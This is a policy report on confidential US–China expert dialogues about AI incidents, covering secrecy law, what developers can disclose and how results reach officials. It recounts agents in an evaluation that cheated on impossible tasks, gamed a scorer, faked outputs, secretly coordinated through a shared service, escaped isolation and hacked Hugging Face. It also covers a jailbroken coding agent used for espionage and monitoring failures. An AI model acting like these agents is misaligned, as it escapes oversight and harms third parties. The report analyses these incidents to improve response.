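The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress extended it for a short period, so a host should check whether it is in force. Even if it is, it would not cover every kind of AI failure.

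### When a developer has shareholders

Anthropic shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI was reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Under Regulation FD, a US securities rule, a listed company must publish important undisclosed information if a senior official gives it to investment professionals or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The rule does not generally forbid confidential talks with regulators or scholars.

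But some of those scholars may own shares. Khaleej Times expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires, and former employees may now work for research groups that join such talks. A foundation that sponsors the talks may own shares too. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks. A shareholder who had learned this at a private meeting the week before could have traded on it.

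Regulation FD makes an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The Chatham House Rule would probably not be enough, because it allows participants to use what they hear. A host can ask everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement and promise not to trade, and can keep anyone who refuses out of the sensitive sessions. The company's lawyers can also remove information that investors would consider important, but this may also remove the most useful details.

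### Subpoenas and freedom-of-information requests

American courts and congressional committees can issue subpoenas ordering people to produce documents or testify. Some states protect the mediation of legal disputes from disclosure, but a general dialogue might not qualify. A promise of secrecy may not withstand a subpoena. Boston College researchers recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep the recordings secret until the interviewees died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed the recordings, and the courts ordered the college to hand over some of them.

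Participants can reduce the risk by taking few notes and agreeing beforehand when they will delete them. They must stop deleting notes once they expect a lawsuit or investigation where the notes might be relevant. A developer should keep its lawyers' analysis of an incident out of the meeting, because sharing it can end its legal protection. If the co-chairs keep a joint record, they need to write it knowing that a court may read it.

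The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It does not apply to private hosts, but an official's notes of a meeting may become agency records once filed. The agency can withhold classified material, trade secrets and confidential business information. Companies therefore mark sensitive documents as confidential, or show them to officials without leaving a copy. Many American states have similar laws covering their public universities, so a host such as the University of Texas could also receive requests. Officials' messages can become public in other ways too, as the Australian documents on the Medicare breach did.

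### Chinese secrecy law

China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, forbids unlawfully obtaining or providing state secrets and other documents and data "relating to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before travelling abroad. It also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if leaked. The Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency.

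These laws still allow discussion of published research, general safety methods and invented scenarios. A Chinese engineer could probably explain a published test but would take a serious risk by bringing unpublished records of an attack on a state-owned company. Both the host and the engineer may be unsure where the legal limit is.

Foreign participants face risks as well. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. It accused him of spying and held him for more than 1,000 days. Canada saw the detention as retaliation for its arrest of a Huawei executive, so even a careful researcher might not have avoided it.

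Hosts usually rely on a Chinese partner to get permission and review the questions in advance. They can also meet in a third country and avoid asking for unpublished data. These precautions protect the Chinese participants but also give the authorities in Beijing considerable control over the agenda.

### Four levels of confidentiality

| Level | What participants agree | What it protects against | Main weakness |
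|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | They may use what they hear, but not reveal who said it or who attended | Criticism of individual speakers | The details may reveal the speaker, and rivals may use the information |
| Non-attribution with an agreed summary | Nobody discusses the substance in public beyond a text that all have approved | Conflicting or distorted accounts | Participants leave out whatever embarrasses them |
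| Signed agreement | They keep specified information secret and use it only for stated purposes | Commercial misuse and trading on secrets | Courts can override it, and suing over a breach draws attention to the secret |
| Unacknowledged meeting | They do not confirm that it took place | Attacks on people who cannot afford to be seen together | If it leaks, even a harmless conversation looks suspicious |

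Saunders and colleagues describe a rule that fits the second level. Nobody quotes a participant outside the room or discusses the substance publicly unless everyone agrees, but the meetings are not secret. This is stricter than the Chatham House Rule and suits a dialogue about one company's incident, because even an anonymous account would identify the company. The host can also publish the names of participants who benefit from the publicity and keep the others private, as Guest and colleagues suggest, provided it says the list is incomplete.

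A signed agreement can cover the files a developer shows in one session, while a looser rule applies to the rest of the meeting. The agreement should define the protected information narrowly and allow disclosures that the law requires. It should also let participants report an urgent danger, since otherwise it could prevent an engineer from warning the owner of a system still at risk.

Governments sometimes need meetings that they can deny. In the early 1990s John Major's British government publicly refused to talk to the IRA while it used intermediaries to explore a settlement. Global Brief's *The future of track two diplomacy* (2015) quotes Major's later explanation that he had a responsibility to see whether the IRA's leaders were willing to give up terrorism. The Observer embarrassed the government by revealing the contacts in November 1993. Secrecy had also helped the negotiators at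 Oslo, but an AI developer would have more trouble justifying secrecy. If a secret meeting about one of its own incidents leaked, the public would probably suspect a cover-up.

### How secrets get out

Most ways of breaching confidentiality are simple. A participant can tell a journalist, lose a notebook or forward the summary to a colleague. Interpreters hear everything and often take notes, so they should accept the same rules as the participants. Software that transcribes or translates speech may send a recording to an outside company without the speaker noticing. If something leaks, the host may never find out who was responsible, and accusing the wrong person could end the dialogue.

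Someone may also record a meeting deliberately. In early October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at the company. Mint reports that investigators also found photographs that appeared to show reconnaissance of another room used for sensitive meetings. A host can ask participants to leave their phones outside and have the room searched, but these measures do not stop people from repeating what they heard. Excluding people because of their nationality would offer little protection, since anyone can leak, and it would defeat the purpose of an international dialogue.

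Some participants have to report what happened at a meeting. Americans with security clearances must report certain contacts with foreigners and may need approval for private trips abroad. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work, so a Chinese participant may be unable to refuse official questions about a meeting. Company engineers will normally have to brief their employers. A host should ask about these duties before the meeting, because a promise of total secrecy would force these participants to break either the promise or their duty to report.

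### Telling governments in advance

Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could hide participants' identities from governments, and do not think trying would be desirable. Advance notice gives participants political cover, as it did for the developers in Geneva. It also gives officials time to say what would interfere with their own negotiations. George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, recalls in his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that unofficial initiatives sometimes made him uneasy. More than once he had his staff tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with such an initiative.

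Giving leaders notice can also make it easier for people to attend. Kelman met Yasser Arafat in 1980, partly hoping that he would approve when Palestinians asked about joining a workshop. Most Palestinian participants wanted to be sure nobody would think they were trying to replace the PLO in negotiations with Israel.

The drawback of notifying governments in advance is that participants may prepare for the officials who will question them afterwards. A ministry can tell its scholars what to say or replace an independent expert with one it considers more reliable. A developer may send a lawyer instead of an engineer if its regulator knows that an incident is on the agenda. Notifying only one government would do more damage, because the other participants might suspect that the host was working for it.

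A host can limit the damage by sending every government concerned the same short notice, with the date, the general subject and, if the participants agree, their names. The host should state in the notice that it will not provide a transcript or report what individuals said. Some officials will still question participants after they return home, so the host should warn everyone of this before they decide what to say.

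## Deciding what can be said about an incident or a case of misuse

A developer may have its lawyers' permission to discuss an incident and still not know what is wise to tell foreign experts. The most detailed advice is in *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy written for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. It predates the break-in at Hugging Face by two years.

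### Two ways to say too much

Guest and Williams focus on two dangers. One, which they call "proliferation", is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems that can do harm, such as systems that write code for cyberattacks. Safety knowledge can also help people build such systems. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer away from harm, but also more useful for whatever its owner wants, including an attack.

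The other danger is "unintended capabilities disclosure", revealing how capable a country's or developer's systems are when the government wants this kept confidential. A participant may do so deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while explaining which research a company is funding. A rival can then plan around the strengths it learns of and attack the weaknesses. It may also have been holding back because it was unsure what the systems could do.

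It is less clear whether such disclosures also make countries race more recklessly. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. In a more recent model they cite, this happens only if a small lead makes a developer much more likely to win. Accurate information might also calm a government that overestimates its rival. Guest and Williams therefore base their caution mainly on the risk to national security, and they do not try to weigh that risk against the benefit of preventing an accident.

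### Which topics they rate as safe

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and attempts to make a model misbehave | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| National rules | What each country has learned from regulating AI | The most urgent dangers, if the answer draws on tests of unreleased models |
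| International rules | New institutions, and "red lines" that no developer should cross | Unpublished evidence of which dangerous abilities will come next |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms on what researchers publish | How companies protect their model weights |
| Routes to a catastrophe | Published research | Failures in unreleased systems |
| Safety techniques | Interactions between AI systems, preventing a system from seeking power, spotting abnormal behaviour | Better use of human feedback, and other methods that make models more capable |
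| Tests of dangerous abilities | Whether a model can evade human control | Whether it can help with an attack, such as building a biological weapon |

Participants generally consider published research and broad principles safe to discuss, but not unpublished technical details. Even a safe topic can reveal sensitive information. If a company mentions that it has begun testing for a particular danger, or suddenly tightens its security, listeners may conclude that its models are close to posing that danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the company's stricter safeguards both to the break-in and to the capabilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. A listener who heard only about the safeguards might have guessed that an unreleased model's capabilities were part of the reason.

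Two of the lower-risk ratings look doubtful after the events of 2026. Guest and Williams thought a rival could hardly turn a model's ability to evade control into a weapon, though they accepted that research on evasion might also improve other abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents used much the same skills to escape their test environment and to get into Hugging Face. A host should therefore treat the technical details of both kinds of test as sensitive.

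Guest and Williams also favoured discussing how AI systems interact, because such research does little to make any single system more capable. But cooperation can make a group of agents more dangerous. METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI under control, provided investigators for an outside study of the break-in. The study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents together achieved things that probably none of them could have done alone. A host could still discuss how to stop unauthorised cooperation, but not how to make agents cooperate better.

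Keeping dangerous AI from third countries has also become politically harder to discuss. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused four Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to the Associated Press (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Participants who meant to discuss how their countries could jointly restrain others might spend the session arguing over these accusations instead.

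The ratings suit discussions of risk in general better than discussions of incidents. An incident is a failure in a real and often unreleased system, which Guest and Williams rate as riskier to discuss. A host that followed the ratings strictly would hardly ever discuss a recent case, so it has to decide which facts in each case can be shared.

### Sorting the facts about Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could use a shared software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message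 board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access much earlier, around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop. The shared service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, before the people in charge of the response understood what the messages meant.

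The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. The two companies compared notes and worked out that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the incident the next day.

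The table sorts these facts for a briefing held before the developer publishes them. The last column lists facts the developer should keep out of the talks and give only to people who need them for repairs, such as the maker of the faulty software.

| Subject | Foreign experts | The developer's own government | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Dates of the early signs, the break-in, its detection and the warning to the victim | Detailed logs, and who decided to continue the tests | Names of junior staff |
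| How staff noticed | An alert about unusual use of credentials, after earlier alerts had not stopped the tests | What the monitoring covered and missed | Exact rules that trigger an alert |
| Safeguard that failed | Isolation of the agents from the internet and each other, then communication between teams | Unrepaired weaknesses that may affect other organisations | Attack steps, working code and stolen credentials |
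| The model | An unreleased research model caused most of the harm; it rarely gave up | Test results showing how capable it is | Weights and training methods |
| What changed | Tighter isolation, wider monitoring, clearer authority to stop a test | Evidence that the changes work, and remaining gaps | Layout of the new defences |
| Others affected | Number and type of organisations | Their names and the harm to each | Their private data |

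A developer will be tempted to move its mistakes to the right-hand side of such a table, since most companies would rather avoid headlines like Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other developers could learn a great deal from the decision not to stop the test on 27 June, and an attacker would learn nothing from it. For each fact that a company wants to withhold, the host can ask what a skilled attacker or a rival laboratory could do with it. If there is no good answer, the company is probably protecting its reputation.

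OpenAI published far more than the table would allow, including technical details of the attack. Foreign experts could read those details, but a host would have little reason to go through them in a meeting about detection and response.

Participants should also hear where the accounts differ. OpenAI says a primary cause was cheating by looking up solutions online, though it also mentions agents' attempts to satisfy the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

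### When one side's government stands accused

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over ten days it investigated, banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that attackers had tricked the agent into trying to enter the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

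Anthropic did not publish how it had noticed the hacking campaign or identified the group behind it, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Whatever its reasons, this left Chinese experts unable to examine the basis for its claim. The day after the announcement, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but criticised "accusations made without evidence".

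OpenAI's engineers could discuss the Hugging Face incident as their own company's failure. A Chinese expert asked to discuss the espionage case would have to defend the government, criticise it in front of Americans or say nothing, which others might take as agreement. Someone who depends on an official permit to travel will probably defend the government. Chinese participants can also bring counter-accusations, which would draw the discussion away from AI. In March 2025, when the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals for hacking, Lin called the United States the world's "No.1 'hacking empire'" and cited two attacks on Chinese technology companies that China blamed on American intelligence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025)).

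Disclosure is also difficult for the American side, because if Anthropic's account is right, anything the company tells Chinese participants about its detection methods may reach the people it was trying to detect.

A host can set attribution aside by getting both sides to agree to treat the attacker as unknown during the session. Anthropic's code name for the group, GTG-1002, does not identify a country. The host should state in the record that participants took no position on who was responsible. Otherwise, an official could later claim that the Americans had dropped the accusation or that the Chinese had accepted it.

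Participants could still discuss many questions that don't depend on who gave the attackers their orders. They could ask how Anthropic measured the AI's share of the work, how soon a developer that is still investigating should warn a victim, and what a Chinese developer would do if it found foreigners misusing its model. They could also discuss how a company in one country can alert a victim in the other without sending its customers' data abroad.

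But a code name gives little protection in a case this famous. A host might do better to begin with a case involving a criminal gang that both governments want to stop, or to have each side bring one case with the suspected country's name removed. Setting attribution aside also means nobody in the room can ask the accused government to stop. That demand belongs in official talks. A developer should not agree to withdraw a public accusation in exchange for a meeting.

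### Reasons for keeping quiet

Chinese laboratories have valuable reputations abroad. Many publish their models' weights for anyone to use, and about 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A laboratory that admitted a dangerous fault in a published model could not recall the copies, and would give its critics new material. In their September advisory, the American agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said their extraction of American capabilities was "likely with Chinese government awareness". An engineer from one of these companies could reasonably expect a private admission to appear in the next advisory.

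The Chinese government might also prevent its companies from talking. The summary of an autumn 2026 podcast episode with Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, cites the country's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would "shut the door" after a major AI security incident rather than share what happened. Schaefer thinks Chinese leaders do take AI risk seriously but reject the idea that China's own progress is the problem.

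The forecast relies on an analogy with a disease outbreak, but an AI failure that spread quickly abroad might give the Chinese government more reason to ask for help. A host should still plan for the authorities to withhold information. It can ask Chinese laboratories to agree on what a briefing would contain before an incident occurs, and to practise on minor failures. If the authorities then stop the laboratories from talking, foreign participants will at least know which questions have gone unanswered.

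Americans worry about helping a rival. A developer that explains how it keeps its agents under control may help a Chinese competitor build agents that customers or soldiers can trust. Some policymakers also complain, Guest and Williams note, that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk. After the September advisory, an American engineer who gave Chinese developers even harmless advice might face awkward questions in Washington.

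Withholding information about an incident can also do harm. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the July break-in. It has an interest in presenting the danger as an industry-wide problem, but if it is right, Chinese laboratories will face similar failures whatever the Americans tell them. An agent that escapes from a test in Shanghai could enter an American hospital's network, much as an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. Warning Chinese laboratories that agents given impossible tasks may start to cheat would help prevent such incidents and do little to make Chinese models more capable.

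### A template for the briefing

The developer can fill in a form of about two pages and send it to participants before the meeting. The right-hand column uses published facts about the Hugging Face case.

| Item | What the developer provides | Hugging Face example |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Date, version and any corrections | 26 August 2026; review of early warning signs still under way |
| Warnings | Victims and authorities it has contacted, and reports it has filed | Hugging Face contacted on 20 July |
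| Setting | Test or customer use, and which safeguards were off | Internal cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards |
| Main dates | Early sign, break-in, detection, warning to victim, shutdown | About 26 May, 11 July, 19 July, 20 July, 25 July |
| Detection | What revealed the problem, and which signs staff missed | Alert about credentials; no halt after an alert on 27 June |
| Failure | The type of safeguard, in a sentence or two | Agents could reach the internet and each other through a shared service |
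| Harm | What is known, ruled out and still uncertain | Private data and code taken from Hugging Face; no effect on OpenAI's customer data |
| Causes | Best explanation, confidence in it, and other views | Impossible tasks, persistence and unauthorised cooperation; disagreement about motive |
| Changes | Measures completed, measures planned, and how to test them | Stricter isolation; monitoring of agents' reasoning, with a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes |
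| Omissions | Each subject left out, and why | How the main model was trained; intellectual property |
| Request | What the developer wants from the others | Whether their agents have also found ways to communicate |

The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the early sign in May, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials one day after the alert. Participants can see from these dates alone that the company's main problem was recognising what its staff had seen, so the discussion should concentrate on that.

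Early accounts of an incident will contain mistakes. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first public notice of 21 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections, unlike silent changes, preserve what an organisation knew at each point. A briefing on misuse can follow the same form, with a note under "Causes" that the session will not discuss who was responsible.

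### Checking claims without seeing secrets

Participants cannot tell from a briefing whether it is true. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that after the break-in, METR called on developers to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation. The study by Wijk and colleagues is a model for checking a developer's claims and also shows what can go wrong in doing so.

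The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke at length with nine researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could state whether the removals mattered. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

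They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. If 3% of messages came from agents missing from the records, the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A reviewer who traced all 100 could therefore be fairly confident that less than 3% was missing. The test would not detect messages that someone had deleted before the reviewer drew the sample.

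The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI asked the investigators to look mainly at one week, 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, three subjects that foreign experts would probably ask about first. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised the terms as extremely restrictive and called for the access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have.

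Time and tools also limited the investigation. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators substantially revised their findings after going back twice. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they studied contained outputs that agents had faked, all in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, so a reviewer should ask which records each one covers.

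A dialogue could adapt this model as follows:

1. When it discovers an incident, the developer makes a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and gives the code to the host.
2. Both sides agree on two or three reviewers, whom the host pays. The developer gives them its completed briefing and access to the records on its own premises.
3. The reviewers choose their own samples and compare the developer's records with the victim's.
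4. They rerun part of the incident against the new safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and a reviewer could test this without describing the monitoring to anyone.
5. They mark each claim in the briefing as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked, and state whether the developer withheld anything that could change their conclusions.
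6. Participants may ask the reviewers a few yes-or-no questions. The host should limit the number, because 20 such answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities.

The fingerprint shows whether anyone changed the records after the developer made the fingerprint, but not whether the records were accurate to begin with. The victim's records are a better safeguard because the developer does not control them. In the espionage case, reviewers could ask the affected organisations when Anthropic warned them, but they could not confirm who was behind the attack without seeing evidence that Anthropic wants to keep secret.

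Choosing the reviewers will be difficult. An American developer is unlikely to let a Chinese reviewer read its agents' records, and export rules might forbid it. A Chinese laboratory would have similar objections to an American reviewer. Reviewers from a third country might be acceptable to both, provided they have the technical skill and each side's laboratories accept the same terms. If the two sides cannot agree on anyone, the host can still ask the victim to check the dates and the account of the harm, and the host can mark the rest of the briefing as unverified.

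## Passing results to governments

A dialogue may produce an accurate account of an AI incident and good advice about the next one, but a government can use them only if they reach it. Ronald Fisher, a social psychologist who studied unofficial peacemaking, described two kinds of result that can pass into official decisions: changes in how participants see the other side, and products such as a draft framework for negotiations. A draft is easier to pass on because an official can read it in ten minutes, while colleagues who did not attend the dialogue have little reason to adopt a participant's new view of the other side.

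### Routes into government

The easiest route is for a participant to go home and brief an official on what the other side said, as the Americans in the Thailand group planned to do at the Pentagon. However, the official hears one person's version, and the other government may hear a different one.

Participants can also bring results into government by later taking roles there. Kelman believed that his workshops helped prepare the 1993 Oslo agreement partly because some participants became negotiators or advisers. He also credited the workshops with supplying ideas and making the political mood more open to a settlement. A host cannot arrange such a career move and may wait years for one. An AI engineer who joined a government testing body would similarly bring knowledge of how developers think, though a former employer might object to some uses of it.

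A written draft can reach officials who never meet its authors. Officials can copy a definition from it into their own proposal without saying where they found it, which makes the draft more useful to them and its influence harder to trace.

An unofficial channel sometimes becomes official, as it did in the Oslo talks when Israel sent a senior civil servant to join the two Israeli academics. A developer's security engineer and a government evaluator who met in a dialogue could likewise become the named contacts for emergencies, if both employers agreed.

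Esra Çuhadar, a political scientist who studied Israeli-Palestinian talks on water and Jerusalem, points out that results can also move down to the public or sideways to other unofficial groups. Sideways movement matters more for AI than for a border dispute, because developers can often act on a result themselves.

### Why results get lost

Participants who come to think better of the other side return to colleagues whose opinions have not changed. Kelman warned that participants can grow so close to each other that they lose credibility at home. A Chinese engineer who came back from San Francisco praising OpenAI's openness might attract suspicion in Beijing and persuade nobody.

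The host may also know the wrong officials. White House and State Department staff led the American side in the 2024 Geneva talks on AI. By September 2026, AI had become part of trade talks led by the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. A host that had spent two years getting to know diplomats would have needed to start again with finance officials.

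Timing causes other failures. Officials tend to file away an idea that arrives before they have a use for it, and they resist one that would reopen a text they have just settled. A paper may also go undelivered because the host and the participants each expect the other to deliver it.

Nobody knows how often each of these failures occurs. Fisher's comparisons focused on conflicts where unofficial talks seemed to have helped, and few people write about memoranda that ministries ignored.

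A host can prevent some failures by asking each side, before the first meeting, to name an official who wants the results and a deputy in case that official leaves. Participants can then agree on a one-page note and give the same text to their own governments on the same day. The note should contain a question specific enough for an official to answer. "Should one government alert the other when an agent has entered a public system but taken nothing?" would get a more useful reply than "How can our countries communicate better about AI?"

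### Tajikistan: a memorandum before the talks

Civil war broke out in Tajikistan in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, belonged to a Dartmouth Conference task force on regional conflicts. In 1993 the task force began bringing together Tajiks from the warring factions, with Russians and Americans taking turns to chair. Saunders called the method "sustained dialogue", and it depended on the same people meeting repeatedly.

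In March 1994 the participants issued their first joint memorandum, on how negotiations might work. Official talks under the United Nations began the next month. Saunders and his colleague Randa Slim later quoted a senior Tajik official as saying that, after six meetings of the dialogue, nobody could credibly claim the government and the opposition were unable to negotiate.

This is better evidence than the dates alone, because the official described a particular argument that the dialogue had defeated. But it comes from the organisers, and there were other pressures to negotiate. The United Nations had already sent an envoy, and Russia, whose troops supported the government, also wanted talks. A memorandum alone could hardly have led a government to arrange a negotiation in one month.

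The dialogue continued after the official talks began. In a memorandum of May 1996, participants said the main obstacle to peace was the lack of an adequate understanding on how regions, parties and nationalities would share power. The peace agreement of June 1997 gave the opposition 30% of government posts. Power sharing was an obvious subject for any settlement, so negotiators may not have taken the idea from the dialogue. Observers generally regard the dialogue as an important part of the peace process but are unsure how much it contributed.

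AI talks could also continue after an official channel opens. Officials handling an alert would concentrate on stopping the harm, and experts could later examine whether the alert arrived in time and contained the right information.

### Restoring US-China military contacts

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, a meeting of defence officials and a meeting on safety at sea. The United States wanted to resume these contacts, but a formal proposal could have led to a public refusal. In June 2023 China did refuse a meeting between the two defence ministers, citing American sanctions on its minister, Li Shangfu.

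Sarah Beran, then on the National Security Council, told KPBS that the Americans first used unofficial talks to test ideas for resuming contact with China. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the two countries' top officers spoke the following month.

In this case the ideas came from government officials, who sent them out through private experts, learned how the Chinese participants reacted, and used what they learned. Beran took part in the decisions, so her account is good evidence that American officials found the talks useful. But she did not name the dialogues or describe the Chinese response. The talks were also only one influence. China dismissed Li in October 2023, which removed one obstacle, and both presidents wanted something to announce at their summit.

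If a scholar in a dialogue presents a ministry's idea as a personal one, the other side may feel deceived when it learns the truth, which can cause trouble for the host. The host can ask participants whether officials know about a proposal, without asking which officials or what they think of it.

For AI, a government could use the same method to find out whether the other side would accept alerts from a technical institute rather than a ministry. If the answer were no, neither government would face a public rejection.

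### Submarine missiles and the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel

The United States and the Soviet Union began official talks on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation, while Kissinger negotiated through a back channel in Washington with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

In May 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on an outline that combined limits on missile defences with a freeze on some offensive weapons. Smith learned of it just before the public announcement. The outline did not settle whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines. Dobrynin had asked about this, and Kissinger had indicated that the United States could accept either answer.

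Soviet negotiators therefore had reason to think they could leave the submarines out. Smith's delegation did not know what Kissinger had told Dobrynin and pressed to include them. The question mattered because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly. Kissinger had to raise it again with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972.

The agreement signed that May allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on 62 modern submarines and the United States up to 710 on 44. To go above 740, the Soviet Union had to retire older launchers, so up to 210 of its 950 would be replacements. Critics, including Smith, thought Kissinger's secrecy had weakened the American position. His defenders reply that the official talks were deadlocked and the channel produced an agreement. It may well have done so, but Kissinger could have kept the talks secret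 from the public and still asked one of Smith's experts which weapons the freeze should cover.

An official with no technical adviser could make a similar mistake about AI. Suppose a president's aide privately agrees that governments will report only incidents involving "deployed" models. The aide may mean any model in use, while the other side means models on sale to customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, so the two governments would disagree about whether to report such a case. A few experts should review the wording before leaders approve it, and both sides should record what they decided about difficult cases.

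### The official US-China talks on AI

American and Chinese officials met for a day in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office. The two countries' leaders reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons at a separate summit in November 2024.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Their understanding was essentially to keep talking. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* counts better communication about AI risks among the agreements from the May and September summits.

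Bessent made the more specific proposal on 20 September, when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Some accounts shortened this to the two countries' "first dialogue on AI", which overlooks their earlier talks in Geneva.

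Developers were publicly lobbying for something similar. On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, to be set up after smaller agreements and ways of verifying them were in place. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg notes the resemblance to Bessent's proposal, but Bessent made that proposal three days before Amodei spoke, so the speech cannot have inspired it. Earlier private conversations might have inspired it, or the two men might have separately drawn the same conclusion from the summer's incidents.

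On 25 September, after the summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's statement the next day used "AI" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The one other small difference is that the White House promised another exchange "by" November and China promised one "in" November.

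Trump had sounded much less interested the day before. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Because the administration is so divided in public, anyone passing results to it has to ask whether the official who welcomes the results has the president's support.

On 10 November, a week before the summit, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations what he expected from the next round. He wanted the two sides to share their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. The committee hosts several unofficial dialogues, so the speech gave a track-two organiser a direct account of the government's aims.

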